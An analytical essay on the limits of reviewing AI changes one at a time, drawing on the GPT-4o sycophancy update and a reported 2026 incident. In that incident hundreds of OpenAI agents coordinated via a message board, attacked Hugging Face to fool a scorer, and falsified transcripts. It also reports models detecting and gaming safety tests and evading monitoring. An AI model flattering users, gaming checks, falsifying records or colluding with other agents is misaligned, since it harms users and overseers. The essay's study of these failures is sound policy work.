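AI has already caused some harm that nobody noticed when checking the parts one at a time. The two best-documented cases come from OpenAI. In April 2025 several changes to one model went wrong together, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) joined an attack on another company. Critics of case-by-case evaluation also fear much larger harm to society as a whole, but that is still a forecast, with thinner evidence behind it.

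### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was far too agreeable, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

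OpenAI usually prepares such an update by testing many small adjustments separately, combining them in one model, and evaluating that model before launch. In much of the training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's behaviour therefore depends on which signals the developers choose and how much weight they give each.

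The April update included changes meant to make better use of people's feedback, what ChatGPT remembered about them, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This seems sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

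A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 3 points less than an honest one on the main signal, and developers try three new signals that each favour the flattering answer by 1.25 points. The honest answer still leads by 1.75 points with one new signal and by 0.5 with two. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.75 higher, and because training favours the higher-scoring answer, it pushes the model towards flattery. Developers who tested each new signal alone would see an honest model in all three tests.

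They could avoid this by adding the signals one at a time and testing the model after each, as Ana did with the hospital's tools. But that works only if one of the tests measures flattery, and none of OpenAI's launch tests did. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model, which did well on standard sets of questions. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Those with the new model seemed to like it. The clearest warning came from expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good results against a few testers' impressions and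 launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The episode is weaker evidence against case-by-case evaluation than it first appears, since OpenAI reviewed the combination as well as the parts. It approved both because it wasn't measuring what went wrong. The user trial probably had the same weakness as the new reward signal. Both depended on whether people liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both.

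It is also unclear how much of the flattery came from the changes interacting. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which sounds like a single mistake. A few days later, it attributed the flattery to a combination of changes. Neither account includes an experiment in which OpenAI removed the changes one at a time to see how much flattery remained. If the thumbs-up signal alone would have caused most of it, a good test of that one change would have been enough to catch the problem.

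By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People who favour small steps expect mistakes to end this way, with somebody noticing the fault and undoing the change within a week. But the rollback couldn't undo whatever people had already done on the model's advice.

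OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". If so, it can't save much effort by exempting minor updates from review.

### 1,200 agents on one message board

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. One started a message board on a service that the others could reach, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had found it.

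METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying it. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it, and less at stealing the answers.

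In a clear example of an interaction effect, the agents together reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the rest information. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point worked on an assignment that came from this coordinator, directly or through others.

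A review of one agent could still have shown part of the danger. Someone who gave a single agent an impossible task might have seen it try to cheat, and someone who examined the shared service might have noticed that it didn't keep its users apart. But neither would have seen hundreds of agents dividing up the work.

A test of a few agents can miss a rare behavior that becomes likely simply because a company runs many agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A test of 100 agents has only about a 1% chance of finding such an agent. If the company runs 30,000 agents, there is a 95% chance that at least one will start a board, and one is enough because the others only have to find it. The true rate may have been higher than one in 10,000, since an agent had started another, less popular board about five hours earlier.

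Once the attack was under way, though, watching individual agents could have exposed it. METR describes agents whose recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. There were hundreds of such transcripts, and anyone who read one in time could have raised the alarm. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all training and test runs in which models used tools.

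Transcripts are also an imperfect safeguard. The agents looked for ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A reviewer who saw only one agent's transcript might therefore have seen a slightly edited one.

METR's account has limits too. Its counts are estimates, because the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes, and because their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential details. METR also says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting choices, though it stands by its conclusions. Still, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and the messages themselves, far more evidence than outsiders usually get about an AI company's internal failures.

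In the July case, OpenAI ran one large experiment, not really a series of approved changes. The experiment's safety depended on its agents staying apart. A reviewer who evaluated the whole experiment, including all its agents and the services they shared, would have had a fair chance of finding the weakness. That would still have been case-by-case evaluation, but of a much larger case than one model or one agent.

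OpenAI's repairs include barriers of the kind that Taleb and his colleagues recommend. The company now separates its experiments more strictly, has removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and has designed its networks so that one compromised part does not by itself give access to the internet. It has also extended its monitoring. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

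Testing a single agent can also show something about how it would behave in a group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model from September 2026, has a section on unintended communication between agents, part of which covers how the model responds to messages from outside agents. A tester can examine that with one agent and some invented messages, which takes much less computing than running a thousand agents but won't show what a thousand agents would build together.

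### How much does one more model add?

Reviewers who decide whether to release a model often ask about its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what people can already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the idea prominent in "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024), which deals with models that anyone can download. They asked researchers to compare what a criminal could do with such a model to what the criminal could do with a search engine or other available tools, given existing defences. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison. The correction was useful because a model that repeats what is in a public library may sound alarming without making anyone less safe.

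The answer depends on which date "already" refers to. Suppose someone attempting a certain attack with 2021 tools has a 1% chance of success. Suppose also that each new model raises that chance by half a percentage point, and that developers will release any model that adds no more than one point.

| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Points added by this release | Points added since 2021 |
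|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 6.5% | 7.0% | 0.5 | 6.0 |

All twelve models pass review, but an attacker is now seven times as likely to succeed. If the developers had compared each model with the tools of 2021, they would have stopped after the second model.

An up-to-date baseline is right for working out what one decision will change, but a fixed baseline is better for enforcing a limit on the total. This is consistent with the hospital example, where Ana did well with an up-to-date baseline and Ben did badly with an old one. Ana weighed everything each tool would add, good and bad, while the developers here give every model a new allowance of one point and treat anything below it as zero. If they weighed each half point of risk against the model's benefits, they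 might find that all twelve releases were worthwhile, or that none were.

Measuring marginal risk has another weakness when several companies release similar models. Suppose five companies release equally capable models, any one of which would raise the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 4%. Once one model is out, the other four add no further risk. Each company can then truthfully say that withdrawing its own model wouldn't make anyone safer, even though withdrawing all five would lower the risk from 4% to 1%. Getting all five withdrawn would require an agreement or a rule covering the whole class of models.

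OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses both kinds of baseline. It requires safeguards at two levels of dangerous capability, called High and Critical. To judge whether a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much it would help a person with basic training, compared with the tools available in 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares the model with its own researchers in 2024. These baselines stay fixed as new models come out. But when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create.

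A section headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared in April 2025.

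There is some case for an AI company lowering its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stop only 50. If the two models are equally capable, anyone planning an attack will use the rival's, and OpenAI's strictness mainly inconveniences honest customers whose requests look suspicious. Lowering its safeguards until they stop 60 of every 100 attempts might do little extra harm.

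However, the least careful company would then determine how far the others could go. If the rival's safeguards later stopped only 20 attempts, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped only 30. And if a court shut the rival down, attackers would turn to OpenAI's weakened model, but the clause has no condition for raising safeguards again. It also doesn't define an increase in overall risk. If OpenAI measures the increase from the level of risk after the rival's release, it will usually look small, for the same reason as in the table.

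OpenAI may be about to change these rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version, and in November the company was still using the High and Critical levels to classify new models.

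The November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, also show how a baseline can move. OpenAI reported that both did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That is reassuring only if the earlier model was good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, replied that GPT-6 Astra had already seemed "pretty misaligned" to him, and that similar scores mean losing ground when models are becoming more capable. The newer Astra was also better at evading some kinds of monitoring and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a reviewer who compares each model only with the one before it could accept many small changes like these.

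Nobody has shown that an attack succeeded because reviewers let the baseline rise. For now, the table describes a way the rules could fail.

### Slow effects that no company reviews

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deliberately leaves out most slow social harms. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be sudden or impossible to remedy. In 2025 the company moved political persuasion out of the framework, partly because it thought many of the risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". That is reasonable, since a company can't repair a country's politics by testing its own model, but it means somebody else has to look for such harms.

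Harms can grow without any decision that a reviewer could examine. In its review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI noted that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. No update had caused this shift, but it made sycophancy more dangerous, because flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage or stop taking medicine than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

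An approved tool can also move a problem to a part of the work that nobody reviewed. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test all 10. With AI it thinks of 14 and tests 11. It is testing 10% more than before, but after a year 36 hypotheses are waiting to be tested. If the laboratory had judged the tool only by the hours it saved, it would not have foreseen this backlog. If its scientists can tell which ideas are the most promising, they will test those first and lose little by leaving the rest. If they can't, a good idea may wait behind dozens of poor ones, and the laboratory may be worse off than before.

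### Could people lose control without any single disaster?

Some researchers expect slow effects to do harm on a much larger scale. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by slowly eroding people's influence over the economy, culture and government. They think this could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system setting out to seize power. This is a forecast, as nothing like it has happened yet.

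The argument starts with the reasons these systems serve people at all. One is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Leaders who treat people badly enough risk strikes, emigration or revolt, so even selfish leaders have some reason to keep people reasonably well off.

AI could weaken that reason gradually, with each step making the next one easier. A company replaces some of its staff because AI does the work more cheaply, and its competitors follow to avoid losing business. The government then collects less tax from wages and more from the companies that own the AI, so it gives those companies more attention. The companies use their influence to get rules that suit them. Meanwhile, people increasingly get their news and entertainment from AI systems.

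Suppose AI takes over 5% of the remaining human work each year. In any single year this looks manageable. After 20 years, people do about 36% of the work they used to, and a general strike that could once have stopped the whole economy would stop roughly a third of it. Workers have lost wages and much of their power to object to the next 5%.

The self-torturer can stop turning the dial whenever he decides to, even at a late setting. But if Kulveit and his colleagues are right, every step with AI also makes it harder for people to stop. Waiting until the harm is obvious would then fail even if everyone eventually agreed that the harm was real.

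In "Two Types of AI Existential Risk" (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, slowly make society less resilient. Then a shock arrives that a healthier society would have survived. The hospital that gradually lost the clerks who could run it on paper was similarly vulnerable, though it seemed fine until the computers failed.

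Under Kasirzadeh's account, there should be visible damage before the end, such as more frequent breakdowns and slower recoveries. Under Kulveit's, the economy could grow quickly and most services could improve for years while people's influence declined. An official who watched only for damage might miss that decline.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks gradual loss of control into steps that people can examine separately, and classes it as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents involved. In its main example, AI becomes capable enough for wide use, companies replace workers, and people who can't find paid work can no longer afford what they need to live. Much of the remedy therefore lies outside the laboratories, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

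One objection is that a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, so that losing jobs would not lead to poverty. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that the payments would last only as long as the government had a reason to continue them. People who live on such an income can't threaten to stop working. They can still vote, so the dispute is about how well elections protect people who have no other power. Pensioners in democracies do rather well without working, but they live among workers, many of whom expect to become pensioners themselves.

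Another objection is that AI might help people defend their interests. Someone with a loyal AI adviser could quickly find out which candidate or contract would leave them worse off, and millions of people could use such advisers to organise. This would help if people were losing influence because they didn't understand what was happening, but much less if they had nothing left to bargain with.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both forecasts, points out that both assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people's position gets worse. This isn't guaranteed, because AI companies need electricity, investors and customers. If workers lost their incomes, they would stop buying things, and some of the money for new models might disappear. If surveillance and manipulation destroyed trust, people might refuse to use AI systems.

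The assumption seems a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's forecast, in which AI damages the same society that has to keep its development going. In Kulveit's forecast, companies could sell mostly to one another and to governments, so they might keep growing as ordinary customers became poorer. But even then, people would have to take no effective action during the years when they still could.

Some public bodies can still reverse the adoption of AI. In 2026, Los Angeles blocked generative AI on its pupils' devices without asking the companies' permission. Kulveit and his colleagues don't claim that such reversals are already impossible. They recommend measuring people's influence, strengthening it where possible and moderating the growth of AI's influence in a way that still lets society benefit from AI. If their forecast is right, governments will probably find such reversals harder as taxes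 on wages provide a smaller share of their revenue.

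## Can a single change be judged well enough, and in time?

If AI becomes harder to reverse as people come to depend on it, reviewers should judge each change early, but that is when they know least about it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and later writers named it the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects on society. By the time they know those effects, businesses, laws and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission that studied the motor car in the early 1900s and thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. People could already see the dust, but nobody could have confidently predicted what cars would do to cities.

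Suppose a school district buys an AI tutor. After one term, removing it would cost $1 million, but nobody can tell yet whether it helps or harms pupils. After four years, it is clear that the tutor is harmful and will do another $10 million worth of harm if it stays. But the district has thrown out its old textbooks and let its teaching assistants go, so removing the tutor would now cost $15 million. Since that is more than the harm it would prevent, the district will sensibly keep a tutor it knows to be bad.

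Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies whose faults show up quickly and which they can change without much expense, because he did not think better forecasts would solve this problem. The district could sign a one-year contract and keep its textbooks in storage. It would save less money, but it could still reverse its decision.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly about entrenched technology, but a bad rule can also become entrenched as it gains staff, a budget and defenders.

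The seriousness of the dilemma depends partly on how a developer releases its AI system. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day because it ran the model on its own computers. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer that lets people download a model's weights can never recall them. Its last chance to change course is therefore before release, when no one has yet learned anything from the model's use.

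### Capability tests wear out

Reviewers of a frontier model usually want to know first what it can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026.

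Growth like this makes the tests too easy to measure new models precisely. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge that model, so the 95% confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A reviewer could not tell whether the model had hardly improved on the last one or could do tasks thirteen times as long. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to Cotra's original guess, although METR had added harder tasks by then, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

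Harder tests also take more human work to prepare. Suppose evaluators want 50 tasks of 27 hours each, and ask three people to do every task to measure how long it takes. That would take 4,050 hours, about two years' work for one person. At the present rate, horizons will be ten times as long in a year, and the same procedure would take about 20 years' work. Evaluators can estimate the times instead, as METR already does for many of its longest tasks, but then the measure depends partly on guesses.

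In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to see how much uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the results. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 27 hours would really be 12 or 62 hours. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a particular model can do, which is what someone reviewing that model needs to know.

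Tasks that a computer can check automatically also leave out much of what people do at work. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on such tasks too. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models some of its staff's real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

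Bengio and colleagues call this kind of mismatch an "evaluation gap", and they think it applies to risk as well as usefulness. A model that disappoints the company using it might still be very good at breaking into computers, because an attacker can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the most important results. METR estimates that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The low end would mean that AI has made a modest difference, and the high end that laboratories may be close to recursive self-improvement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,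 and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had a good reason for the redactions, which was to avoid helping other developers speed up, but legislators and the public therefore have to take much of the estimate on trust.

### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests can predict how a model will behave only if it behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers might miss dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI has since confirmed that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

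Chinese models have changed in the same way. The laboratory Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly as much as American models within a few months.

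In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know someone is watching. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. For example, an agent that thinks it is in a test of speed might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

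A smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), gave a more worrying result. LessWrong contributor peralice gave two Anthropic models a test designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of its attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so it had not simply become honest.

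peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, a reviewer who saw only the 7% would underestimate the cheating in the other version nearly fivefold, and even the 34% comes from an artificial trap. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line also gave the model a strong hint about what the test measured.

Tests can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. Developers can correct for this if they know how large the gap is, and OpenAI has begun to track it. But they can measure the gap only by comparing tests with real use, so, as in Collingridge's dilemma, they get some of their best evidence about a model after people have started using it.

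A limited release is one way to assess a model before the public can use it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, it gave access only to "trusted partners", because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Reviewers can learn something from a few hundred careful users and still withdraw the model, but they won't see what criminals or unhappy teenagers would do with it.

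### What can 52 studies tell a school?

Social effects take even longer to measure, because researchers have to wait for people to learn, work or fall ill. In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues published a Stanford review of research on generative AI in education. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection, about 3%, met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 used a randomised trial or a similar design, but only 32 of those met the standard. Walker and colleagues used a language model for the first round of screening and say that it may have missed some good studies.

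The 52 papers give some support to people who want to judge uses separately. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject with or without AI. Those with AI knew more about it immediately afterward and a week later. But students who mainly had the AI draft their essays lost their advantage when they later had to write without it. In another study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of what they understood.

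Small details of a product can matter a lot. An AI tutor added to a mathematics program for American middle schools helped pupils with the material they practised, but only when the program required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. Studies of other details have produced contradictory results. Turkish high school students did better with a tutor that gave hints than with an ordinary chatbot, while American college students did better when they got the answer and an explanation immediately.

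A school that looked only at test scores or asked people whether they liked the product would miss some effects. Students often enjoyed learning with AI even when it didn't help them learn more. When secondary teachers in Turkey got an AI tool to help with their teaching, their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told the students about it. Average test scores did not change significantly, but scores fell among the weaker teachers' students.

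Walker and colleagues conclude that schools should evaluate particular tools, for particular purposes, in the place where they will use them. This is good advice, but few schools can follow it alone. In one of the larger trials they reviewed, 770 Taiwanese high school students took a five-month programming course, and an AI system that chose the order of exercises raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. A simple trial needs about 700 students with the tool and 700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Los Angeles could run a trial that large, but a single school couldn't. Some of the studies in the review had only 20 to 24 participants and would probably have missed anything but a very large effect.

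The Taiwanese students used a tutor built on GPT-4o, a model several generations old by the time the review appeared. Their results may still apply to newer tutors, since the order of exercises probably matters whichever model sets it. But nobody knows how far they apply, and no study in the review shows whether gains from AI last for years. A school deciding this autumn on a product released in the summer will have to rely on evidence about earlier products.

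### What happens during a 90-day review?

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, the frontier time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/110) over *t* days. That is about 1.5 during a 60-day review and 1.8 during a 90-day one. If the best public model could do 27-hour tasks when a 90-day review began, the best at the end could do tasks of about 48 hours. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by at most 10%, which would put the 90-day factor between about 1.7 and 1.9.

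The model under review stays the same during those 90 days, so if the reviewers show that it is safe in March, it will normally still be safe in June, unless people attach new tools to it or find new uses for it. But other models improve in that time. A model that would have been the most capable in the world in March may be ordinary by June, so it adds less danger and less benefit than the reviewers expected.

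A task that is 1.8 times as long isn't 1.8 times as dangerous, or even necessarily 1.8 times as hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, equal multiples of length did correspond to roughly equal steps in difficulty. So the calculation is a fair guide to how much harder the software tasks get, but it doesn't show whether a model has crossed a threshold that matters, such as being able to run a laboratory's research.

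The effect of a review also depends on what it delays. If it delays only public releases, laboratories can keep working on the next model. The public then gets each model 90 days later, but development continues just as fast.

Suppose instead that a laboratory finishes a new model every 120 days but must wait for a 90-day review before using it to build the next, as under the wait Amodei has proposed. Each generation then takes 210 days. If every generation brings the same improvement as before, the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 6.3, and horizons grow nearly fourfold in a year instead of tenfold. The figures of 1.5 and 1.8 would then be too high, because they assume the review doesn't slow progress.

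Ninety days is also far too short to collect the kind of evidence Walker and colleagues did, because the Taiwanese course alone lasted five months. In ninety days, reviewers can find out whether a model will help someone write a computer virus, but not whether it will make pupils worse at writing essays.

### Two ways to be wrong

When the evidence is poor, reviewers will sometimes approve a harmful change and sometimes block a good one. Collecting better evidence can reduce both errors. Without it, a stricter reviewer approves fewer harmful changes but blocks more good ones, so someone has to decide which error is worse.

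Whether reviewers should approve a change depends heavily on how long a wrong approval or a wrong refusal would last. Suppose a bad change does as much harm each month as a good one does good. Let *p* be the chance that the change is bad, *A* the number of months before people would notice and undo a wrong approval, and *R* the number of months before someone would reconsider a wrong refusal. The expected loss is *pA* from approving and (1 − *p*)*R* from refusing, so reviewers should approve the change when *p* is less than *R*/(*A* + *R*).

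| Change | Months to undo a bad approval | Months to undo a bad refusal | Approve if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI essay marker, one-term trial | 3 | 12 | 80% |
| The same essay marker, four-year contract | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| AI tool for choosing drugs in an epidemic | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Powerful model that anyone can download | 600 | 12 | 2% |

The months are invented, but the essay marker example shows how much reversibility matters. A school can reasonably try the marker for a term even if it will probably turn out badly, because the school would soon stop using it. If the school has to sign a four-year contract, the seller should have to provide good evidence first. In the epidemic, nobody can undo a mistaken refusal, because the epidemic will be over before anyone reconsiders, so the burden of proof should fall on people who want to block the tool.

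Nobody can withdraw the downloadable model, so the table counts 50 years of harm. The model's supporters would have to show that the chance of harm is below 2%, or below 0.2% if a bad model did ten times as much harm each month as a good one did good. This standard is close to the near-certainty that Taleb and his colleagues demand, but it comes from ordinary weighing of benefits and harms, without treating any loss as infinite.

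Refusals may last longer than the table assumes. Pupils and parents complain about a bad essay marker, but nobody complains about missing out on a good one that the school turned down. If the school took four years instead of one to reconsider a refusal, the threshold for the long contract would rise from 20% to 50%. Reviewers who want to be fair to new products could set a date for reconsidering everything they refuse.

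They also have choices besides yes and no. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. In effect, the companies assumed the models were dangerous in that one respect until shown otherwise, but still made their other abilities available. This approach works only as well as the safeguards, which people can remove more easily from a model they have downloaded.

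### Does poor evidence count against everyone?

Supporters of case-by-case evaluation can reply that blanket positions need evidence too. If METR can't tell whether one model's time horizon is 12 hours or 62, campaigners can hardly know what superintelligence would do. And if only 3% of education papers can show cause and effect, Los Angeles had little more evidence for blocking every AI tool than other districts had for buying them. The same reply applies to people who want to go faster, since they are just as confident about cures and growth that nobody has seen yet.

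The reply is right about overconfidence on both sides, but we can have good evidence about a class of cases and poor evidence about each one. An insurer can predict roughly how many young drivers will crash this year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a school can't use the Stanford review to decide which tutor to buy, but the review gives some support to a general rule against letting AI do pupils' homework for them. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no such record for it. The evidence for a blanket position on superintelligence is no better than the evidence about single systems, and consists mostly of arguments and experience with weaker models.

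Supporters of a halt answer that they don't need better evidence, because people can lift an unnecessary halt but can't undo an extinction. This argument is weaker for a long halt, which also does irreversible harm, but it counts clearly against a policy of always going as fast as possible, which risks extinction on evidence no better than theirs.

The value of waiting also depends on whether people learn anything while they wait. Suppose a developer could release a model that has a 90% chance of bringing 10 units of benefit and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm, and that nobody could withdraw it after release. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 units. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 9 units. If a year of testing would establish for certain whether the model is harmful, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1 units, because the developer would release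 only a good model. If the testing would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50, or 3.1 units, so releasing the model now would be better.

In this example, waiting is worthwhile even if the tests would catch only one in five harmful models, provided they wouldn't reject any good ones. But a model that recognises tests might pass them all, in which case another year of the same tests would add nothing. People who want a pause therefore need better testing almost as much as people who want to review each model.

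The same is true of the school moratoriums. A district that blocks AI for a year and runs no trials will learn little beyond what it hears from other districts. New York could learn something from its high school pilots if it compares the pupils who use the tools with similar pupils who don't.

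## What happened when other fields reviewed changes one at a time?

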